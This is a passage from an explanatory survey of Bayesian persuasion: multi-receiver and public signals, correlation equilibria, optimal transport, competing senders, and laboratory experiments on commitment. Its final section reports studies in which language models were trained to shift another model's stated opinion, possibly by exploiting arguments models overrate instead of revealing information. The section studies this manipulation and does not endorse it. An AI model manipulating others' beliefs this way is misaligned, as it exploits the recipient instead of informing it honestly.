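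In the third case, the sender observes the actual state, draws some other states at random, and solves a small linear program as if these were the only possibilities. The program lets the receiver lose up to a small amount ε by obeying. The sender needs this leeway because he has only samples and can't always be sure that the receiver, who may know the full distribution, will find his favorite recommendation convincing. Dughmi and Xu prove that with samples alone, no method can always be both fully persuasive and close to optimal.

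### One public message for everyone

If several receivers see the same message, they share the same posterior. The sender can work out what they will do at each belief, write his payoff as v(p), and take the concave hull as before. Receivers may mix their actions, so a message no longer corresponds to a recommended action, but the sender still needs no more messages than there are states.

In a variant of the prisoner's dilemma from Dughmi's survey, two players each cooperate or defect. If both defect, their payoffs total −8. If both cooperate, the total is 2θ − 2, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between −3 and 3. Each player prefers to cooperate, whatever the other does, if the expected value of θ is at least 1. A planner who wants the highest total payoff has the same kind of problem as the advertiser:

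| Public message | Chance that they cooperate | Average total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −8 |
| The exact value of θ | 1/3 | −4.67 |
| Whether θ is above −1 | 2/3 | −2.67 |

With a single receiver, a sender who shares her interests should tell her everything. Here, the planner wants what is best for the players jointly but still withholds information, because each player, acting alone, would use it in a way that hurts the other.

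The hull may be hard to compute even with public messages. Dughmi reports that finding the best public signal is NP-hard in a two-player zero-sum game when the sender wants to help one player. In the hardest cases, a good signal must reveal about half the information in the state, and there are too many ways to choose which half. Some auctions are easier, because signals built from simple beliefs come close to the best possible revenue.

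### Different messages for different receivers

Private messages let the sender control how the receivers' actions are correlated. If each receiver cares only about her own action and the sender's payoff is a sum over receivers, the correlation doesn't affect his expected payoff, and he can solve a separate problem for each receiver. The problem becomes harder if his payoff depends on the combination of actions.

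Suppose that 2 students in 6 are excellent and the rest are weak. Their adviser writes to two fellowship programs, and each program funds a student who is at least as likely to be excellent as weak. Like the prosecutor, the adviser can get each program to fund the 2 excellent students and 2 weak ones. He can choose the same 2 weak students for both programs or a different pair for each:

| Letters | Students with at least one fellowship | Students with two | Total fellowships |
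|---|---|---|---|
| The whole truth | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Same letter to both programs | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Different weak students in each | 6 | 2 | 8 |

Separate letters are best if he wants every student to have some funding, and identical letters are best if one fellowship is useless without the other. If he cares only about the total, the choice doesn't matter.

*Computational Aspects of Private Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko and Barman, 2016) studies this problem for two states and any number of receivers who each choose whether to adopt a product. In the good state, the sender recommends the product to everyone. In the bad state, he can recommend it to receiver i with probability at most aᵢ, which depends on her payoffs and the prior. He therefore uses a lottery to choose which group of receivers gets the recommendation, keeping each receiver's probability within her limit. His best payoff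 is again a value of a concave hull, but the underlying function is defined on groups of receivers instead of beliefs. With 30 receivers, there are more than a billion groups.

Babichenko and Barman show that a fast algorithm can find the sender's best lottery if he cares only about how many receivers adopt. If each additional adopter is worth less to him the more he already has, a fast algorithm can guarantee 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best payoff. Guaranteeing any larger fraction is NP-hard.

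### Receivers who affect one another

If the receivers' payoffs depend on each other's actions, v can no longer be a function of beliefs about the state alone. Each receiver has to predict what the others will do, so she needs a belief about what they have learned and what they think she has learned. The ordinary concave hull doesn't capture these beliefs about beliefs.

The designer can avoid the problem by recommending actions. A recommendation rule draws one action for each player, with probabilities that depend on the state, and tells each player only her own action. The rule is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if every player wants to obey when the others do. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, explain that these equilibria describe exactly the outcomes that a designer can bring about by giving the players information. The designer can find the best rule by solving a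 linear program, but the program needs a variable for every state and every combination of actions, so its size grows exponentially with the number of players.

They illustrate this with a government that wants two firms to invest. The good and bad states are equally likely. A firm that invests loses 1 in the bad state and gains, say, 0.55 in the good one. If both invest, each gets an extra ε, which may be negative. Without information, neither firm would invest. The government recommends investment to both firms in the good state and as often as it can in the bad one. It can give both firms the same message, or it can use private messages so that both invest in the bad state as rarely as possible:

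| Extra payoff ε if both invest | Each firm's investment in the bad state, same message | With private messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72% | 69% |
| 0 | 55% | 55% |
| −0.1 | 41% | 45% |

The government doesn't itself care whether the firms act together. But a common message makes a recommendation to invest more attractive when the firms benefit from investing together, while private messages make it more attractive when each firm's investment makes investing less worthwhile for the other.

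The same calculation is useful when there is no designer. An analyst may not know what the firms know, but if ε is 0, no information could lead a firm to invest more than 55% of the time in the bad state. An analyst who knows that the firms already have some information can often narrow the range further.

The linear program assumes that the firms choose the equilibrium the government prefers, an assumption that matters more here than with a single receiver. When ε is 0.1, the best common message leaves each firm just willing to invest if the other does. If each expects the other to stay out, neither invests, and that is also an equilibrium. Kamenica describes a method by Mathevet, Perego and Taneva that also works without this assumption. It finds the best private messages for each belief the players might share, then uses a concave hull to find the best public message to send first.

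### Which beliefs can several receivers hold at once?

Suppose receivers care only about the state and their own actions, but the sender's payoff depends on the combination of their beliefs. For example, he might want two receivers to disagree. Each receiver's beliefs must still average to the prior, but this no longer guarantees that the sender can produce a given combination of beliefs. If the prior is 1/2, one receiver can't be certain of the first state while the other is certain of the second, even though each one's beliefs could average to 1/2.

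A more general condition limits how far the receivers can disagree. Let x and y be their beliefs in the first state, and let A and B be any two sets of beliefs. The probability that the state is the first and x is in A is the sum of x × P(x) over A, and similarly for y and B. The difference between these probabilities can't exceed the chance that x is in A while y is outside B:

sum over A of x × P(x) − sum over B of y × P(y) ≤ P(x in A and y not in B)

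In the impossible example, let A contain only the belief 1 and B only the belief 0. The left side is then 1/2 and the right side is 0, so the inequality fails. With two states and two receivers, a joint distribution of beliefs is feasible if it satisfies this inequality for all A and B, both as written and with the receivers' roles swapped. With more receivers, the conditions become unwieldy.

*Persuasion as Transportation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy, 2023) simplifies the problem by considering each state separately. A receiver's posterior depends only on how often she gets each message in each state, not on what the other receiver sees at the same time. Once the sender has fixed these frequencies, he can pair the two receivers' messages within each state however he likes.

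Finding the best pairing is an optimal transport problem. The original problem was to ship goods from factories to customers at the lowest cost, given how much each factory makes and each customer needs. Here, the first receiver's beliefs correspond to the factories and the second receiver's to the customers, and the sender looks for the pairing with the highest payoff. He solves one such problem for each state, then chooses the best belief distributions for the individual receivers.

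In one example, a financial adviser has two clients and an investment that is equally likely to be low-risk or high-risk. He gets a bonus only if the risk is high, equal to the squared difference between the probabilities the two clients assign to high risk. If he always tells the first client the truth and tells the second nothing, those probabilities are 1 and 1/2 when the risk is high, so his expected bonus is 1/2 × (1/2)² = 1/8.

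He does better if he warns one client, chosen at random, whenever the risk is high. Of 12 cases, 6 are high-risk, and each client gets a warning in 3 of them. A client who hears nothing is in one of the other 9 cases, of which 3 are high-risk, so that client believes the risk is high with probability 1/3. In the high-risk state, the two clients' beliefs are always 1 and 1/3, and the expected bonus rises to 1/2 × (2/3)² = 2/9, which is the highest possible.

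The transport approach also gives a more general version of the hull. For a single receiver, a payoff function is concave exactly when silence is optimal at every prior, so cav v is the smallest function that is never below v and for which silence is always optimal. Arieli and colleagues prove that this description also works for several receivers. Let u be any payoff function that is never below v and for which silence is always optimal. The sender can't earn more with v than with u, and with u he can do no better than leave everyone at the prior. The value of u at the prior is therefore an upper limit on what he can earn with v, and the lowest such limit equals his best payoff.

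This version is harder to use because there is no simple way to recognize the functions for which silence is always optimal. A certificate of optimality requires one number for each state when there is one receiver, but a whole function of beliefs for each receiver and state when there are several.

Even some simple problems remain unsolved. Suppose the prior is 1/2 and the sender's payoff in both states is |x − y| raised to some power β. Arieli and colleagues show that he should tell one receiver everything and the other nothing if β is at most about 2.26. From about 2.41, the adviser's random warnings do better, but the best signal for β between these two values is unknown.

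### Several senders

Competition between senders is easier to analyze in one respect, because the ordinary hull still works. Suppose several senders choose signals at the same time, one receiver sees all the messages, and each sender can make his messages depend on the others' in any way. Each sender can then add any information to what the others provide, but he can't take any away. Kamenica reports that a distribution of posteriors is an equilibrium outcome exactly when every sender's value function equals its own hull at every posterior in that distribution. Otherwise, some sender would gain by splitting one of the posteriors further.

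Suppose the courtroom also has a defense lawyer, who wants as many acquittals as possible and can order tests too. The prosecutor's value function equals its hull at 0 and from 0.5 upward. The lawyer's value function equals its hull below 0.5 and at 1. The only beliefs at which both functions equal their hulls are 0 and 1, so the judge learns the truth about everyone and the prosecutor gets 30 convictions instead of 60. If the prosecutor used his original test, the lawyer could expose one guilty defendant among those flagged, as the journalist did in the earlier example. The judge would then acquit the rest.

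Full disclosure is always an equilibrium with two or more senders, even if they all want the same thing, because none of them can undo what the others reveal. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare competing senders with senders who collude to maximize their total payoff. Colluding senders never reveal strictly more than competing ones, but the two groups may reveal different information, so some receivers could still prefer collusion.

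This result depends on each sender being able to bring about, alone, any feasible outcome more informative than what the others reveal. It can fail if senders have access only to certain tests or choose their signals at random.

The order in which the receiver meets the senders matters as well. In a model by Board and Lu, a buyer visits sellers of the same product one at a time and pays a small cost for each visit. If every seller can see what she already believes, for example through cookies in her browser, and can match his messages to those of his rivals, each seller provides the same signal as a monopolist would. If the sellers can't see her beliefs or perfectly match their messages, they reveal everything as the cost of a visit approaches zero.

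## Do people and language models play as the theory predicts?

In a laboratory, experimenters set the prior and the payoffs, so they know what a perfectly rational player could earn. When people earn a different amount, experimenters can use the data to tell whether the informed side chose badly or the other side responded in a way the theory doesn't expect.

### Using a secret or hiding it

Jacquemet and Koessler (2011), in *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, had 56 pairs of people in Strasbourg play repeated zero-sum games in which one player knew the state. The informed player should reveal everything he knows in the first of the three games, nothing in the second and part of it in the third. The second is the coin-tossing game from the introduction with a prize of 10 instead of 1. The third is Forges's three-column game with every payoff tripled and then raised by 3.

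Each pair kept the same roles and played one type of game 20 times, four times at each length from one to five stages. The two states were equally likely. As a control, another 23 pairs played the coin-tossing game with neither player informed. The table gives the informed player's average payoff per stage, with the hull in the last column:

| Best policy | | 1 stage | 2 stages | 3 stages | 4 stages | 5 stages | Endless game |
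|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal everything | Predicted | 5.00 | 4.50 | 4.33 | 4.25 | 4.20 | 4.00 |
| | Observed | 4.71 | 4.65 | 4.40 | 4.36 | 4.21 | |
| Reveal nothing | Predicted | 5.00 | 3.75 | 3.33 | 3.21 | 3.07 | 2.50 |
| | Observed | 4.62 | 3.14 | 3.53 | 3.09 | 2.65 | |
| Reveal in part | Predicted | 6.00 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| | Observed | 5.52 | 5.22 | 4.45 | 4.60 | 4.75 | |

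Only three of the 15 observed averages differ from the prediction at the 5% significance level. For the coin-tossing game, this is weaker support than it seems, because each stage pays 0 or 10 and the noisy averages make departures from the theory harder to detect. Jacquemet and Koessler report in the working paper that payoffs match the theory in most cases, but write in the abstract of the 2013 journal version that they do "not always coincide". The abstract emphasizes the qualitative results that information never hurts the informed player, that it is worth less in longer games, and that his payoff stays between the one-stage value and the hull.

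The informed players' choices fit the theory less well than their payoffs did. When they should have revealed everything, they played the row that matched the state at least 94% of the time. In the coin-tossing game, they should have matched the state only about half the time until the last stage. They matched it 58%, 71%, 74%, 85% and 98% of the time in the five stages of the longer version, and 89% of the time in the first stage of the two-stage version. They hid more when more stages remained, but always less than the theory predicts.

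Their opponents' mistakes partly made up for this. In the two-stage game, an opponent who trusted the first row would have held the informed players to about 2.8 per stage, but the informed players earned 3.14. In the two-stage version of Forges's game, the opponent should never play the right column in the last stage, but opponents played it 34% of the time. This mistake gave 6 instead of 3 to an informed player who matched the state, which helps explain why the average was 5.22 rather than 4.50.

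Even so, informed players in the coin-tossing game earned more than the uninformed control group at every game length, for example 2.65 against 2.10 with five stages. The experiment provides little evidence about the shape of the hull because the prior was always 1/2.

### Announcing a test and keeping to it

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) tests a version of the courtroom example in the laboratory. An urn holds one red ball and two blue ones, and the computer draws one. The receiver wins $2 for guessing its color, and the sender wins $2 if she guesses red. The sender first announces how often he will send each message for each color. With a known probability, the computer follows the announced rule. Otherwise, the sender sees the ball and can secretly change his plan.

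Fréchette and colleagues' 2019 working paper reports results for 384 New York University students, who each played 25 rounds with changing partners. It analyzes the last ten rounds. The probability that the sender's announced rule applied was 20%, 80% or 100%. In half of the sessions, senders could say anything. In the others, they could not lie, but they could send a neutral message that proved nothing.

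If the sender can say anything and fully commits, he should report all of the red balls and half of the blue balls as red. If he can't lie, he can get the same result by sending the neutral message for those same balls. Without commitment, a sender who can lie conveys nothing, while one who can't lie reveals everything.

The researchers measure informativeness by the correlation between the ball's color and the guess a Bayesian receiver would make. The correlation is 0 if the guess is unrelated to the color and 1 if the guess is always right.

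| Probability that the announced rule applies | 20% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender can lie, predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sender can lie, observed | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Sender can't lie, predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Sender can't lie, observed | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

Commitment made senders more informative when they could lie and less informative when they couldn't, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that under full commitment, senders will be equally informative whether or not they can lie, but the experiment found a large difference.

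Part of the shortfall among senders who could lie comes from the measure. A signal that raises the receiver's belief in red to 0.49 scores 0, the same as silence, because a Bayesian would still guess blue. Fréchette and colleagues also compare the average Bayesian belief in red when the ball is red with the average when it is blue. The theory predicts a difference of 0.25 under full commitment. The difference was 0.30 when senders could lie and 0.69 when they couldn't. By this measure, senders who could lie conveyed slightly more information than the theory predicts, and those who couldn't conveyed much more.

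Fréchette and colleagues trace much of the gap to what they call commitment blindness, in which senders announce the rule they would follow if they had no commitment. When the announced rule applied 80% of the time and senders could lie, about 30% of choices were commitment-blind, with senders announcing that they would say red whatever the ball. Another 46% were close to the optimal strategy. When senders couldn't lie, 33% of choices were commitment-blind, which meant revealing everything. The same mistake therefore makes senders less informative when they can lie and more informative when they can't. An aversion to lying can't explain this pattern, because it would make senders more informative in both cases.

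Senders make a related mistake in an experiment on a different communication game, where they and the receiver want the same thing but the receiver is wary. *Strategic Communication Under Perceived Misalignment of Interests* (Ballyk, 2025) finds that most senders communicate suboptimally, mainly because they don't think through how the receiver will respond to each possible message. They do better when the experimenter prompts them to do so.

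### How receivers respond

Receivers understood that an announcement means more when it binds the sender. When senders could lie and the announced rule, taken at face value, implied a belief above 1/2, receivers guessed red about 40 percentage points more often under full commitment than when the rule applied only 20% of the time.

Receivers were far from the ideal judge, though. In the supplement to the published paper, Fréchette and colleagues examine a simpler version with 70 subjects, full commitment and only two messages. When the belief that the ball was red was above 1/2, a Bayesian would always guess red, but receivers did so 57% of the time. When it was below 1/2, they guessed red 11% of the time. Some guessed blue even when the message proved that the ball was red.

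Most receivers were more consistent than these averages suggest. For 89% of them, a personal threshold accounts for more than 80% of their guesses. About a quarter had thresholds within five percentage points of the one a Bayesian's choices would have shown. Some of the others required too much evidence and some too little, so the average response rises gradually with the belief instead of jumping at 1/2.

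Receivers may turn down a message because they resent the sender, not only because they doubt the arithmetic. At a belief of exactly 1/2, even slight resentment of a sender who keeps the whole gain could decide the receiver's guess. Au and Li designed an experiment around reciprocity, the tendency to return kind or unkind treatment. Their senders chose posteriors directly, so receivers didn't have to do the updating. Fréchette and colleagues report that the results still departed from the standard theory, and errors in applying Bayes' rule can't explain those departures.

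Senders seem to do better when their task is simpler, though not immediately. In pilot sessions described in Quyen Nguyen's 2017 slides, senders picked one of six ready-made signals. Receivers behaved as predicted, but the senders' choices looked random. Fréchette and colleagues report that in Nguyen's full study, a large fraction of senders chose optimally given how receivers behaved. They also cite an experiment by Aristidou and coauthors in which senders' average strategies were close to the prediction. Those senders kept more of the gains when they influenced receivers with information than when they used payments.

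### Does the hull fail, or the assumed receiver?

If receivers don't switch abruptly from guessing blue to guessing red at a belief of 1/2, the sender needs the concave hull of a curve other than the prosecutor's step function. Fréchette and colleagues in effect make this correction. They estimate how often actual receivers guess red after each message, then calculate what different signals would earn.

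Under their estimates, the central prediction still holds that, with full commitment, the sender earns least by saying nothing, more by disclosing everything, and most by disclosing partially. The best signal is more informative than the textbook one. When senders can lie, it has a correlation of 0.60 instead of 0.50, which raises the belief after a red message to about 0.57. At that belief, a receiver who guesses blue gives up about 29 cents on average. A more informative signal was also best for the prosecutor facing a judge who responds smoothly to evidence.

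The senders' own errors widened the gap between the two rules under full commitment. If all senders had responded optimally to these receivers, the gap would have been about a third as large. Commitment-blind senders fall short of the hull, which is consistent with the hull being an upper limit.

Senders also adjusted when the receiver became harder to persuade. In another treatment, with 72 subjects, a correct guess of blue still paid $2 but a correct guess of red paid only 67 cents, which raised the receiver's threshold from 1/2 to 3/4. The difference between average beliefs after red and blue balls rose from 0.30 to 0.42, whereas the theory predicted a rise from 0.25 to 0.63. A sizable minority of senders still chose signals that would have persuaded only a receiver with the original threshold of 1/2.

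*Persuading a Behavioral Agent* (Chen and Lin, 2023) proves that, under natural assumptions, a sender can guarantee almost the full value of the hull if the receiver's response is always close to her best one. The theorem is less useful when receivers ignore strong evidence, as some did here.

Receivers' reaction to the messages' labels is a bigger problem for the method. At beliefs above 1/2, receivers in the two-message version guessed red 62% of the time if the message was "red" but 38% if it was "blue", so v depends on the label as well as the belief. A sender can avoid this by using the labels in their natural sense, as most did, but there is no such easy fix with free text.

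### Language models as persuaders

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, use the language of Bayesian persuasion to test how well one language model can change another's opinion. The sender argues for a claim taken from existing collections of human debates and arguments. The receiver states its position on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). The persuasion gain is the average change in this position over 475 cases, after either one message or three rounds.

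Cheng and You also trained a small sender, Llama-3.2-3B, by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for moving the receiver's position. It trained only against Llama-3.1-8B. These are some of the average gains, with the trained sender's results from the PPO method:

| Sender | Receiver | One message | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.14 | 1.04 |
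| DeepSeek-R1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mistral-7B | 1.48 | 1.81 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | Mistral-7B | 1.21 | 1.34 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained | Mistral-7B | 1.45 | 1.67 |

Stronger senders gained more, and training the small model helped even against receivers it had not trained with. But the choice of receiver mattered more than the sender's strength or training. With one message, the untrained small model moved Mistral-7B five times as far as DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B. These models all date from early 2025 or before, so the results are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

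Cheng and You define the best possible gain as the hull minus v at the prior, but they report gains in scale points rather than as shares of that maximum, so it is hard to say how close any sender came to the optimum. A rough calculation suggests that some gains are larger than the theory allows. Suppose a Bayesian receiver thinks a claim is true with probability p and chooses the point on the scale nearest to 1 + 6p. The graph of v is then a staircase with seven levels, and its hull is always less than one point above it, so no signal could raise the receiver's position by a full point on average. Yet DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral-7B by 1.48 points with a single message.

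The receiver's thresholds might be spaced very unevenly, or it might have started out too skeptical of these claims, so that honest evidence would raise its belief on average. If neither is true, it was not updating by Bayes' rule. Cheng and You acknowledge that language models are not perfectly rational receivers. They had 45 people review 149 conversations between DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B, and concluded that the receiver's updates went in reasonable directions by reasonable amounts. This is some evidence that Llama-3.1-8B, the hardest of the three receivers to move with one message, updates sensibly, but the review did not cover Mistral-7B.

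### An information rule or a good argument?

In Bayesian persuasion, the sender influences the receiver by choosing which cases to pool under the same message. Once the receiver knows the rule for which message is sent in each case, the wording makes no difference, and two messages that lead to the same belief have the same effect.

In Cheng and You's training setup, the sender model receives the actual state in its instructions before writing a message, so it has not committed to a rule. Its reward in the opinion task depends only on the receiver's final position, so a rational receiver would learn to discount its messages, as in cheap talk. But the receiver's parameters stay fixed during training. The sender can therefore improve by finding arguments that this receiver or language models in general overrate, without getting better at choosing what to reveal.

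The other evidence of strategic disclosure is also indirect. Cheng and You find that larger models' messages become less similar to one another as a conversation goes on, and they use this variety as a proxy for how much the messages reveal about the state. But a sender can vary its wording without revealing anything, or reveal a great deal by changing one word. Cheng and You also classified the persuasive techniques in the messages and found that the most common were evidence, credibility and impact. The theory covers evidence only if it depends on the state in a way the receiver understands.

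*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) comes closer to the original game because the receiver can adapt too. Both players are language models, and the method searches for prompts that give each player a better strategy. A phrase that works only because the receiver is naive won't work for long, since the search can find a prompt that leads the receiver to discount it.
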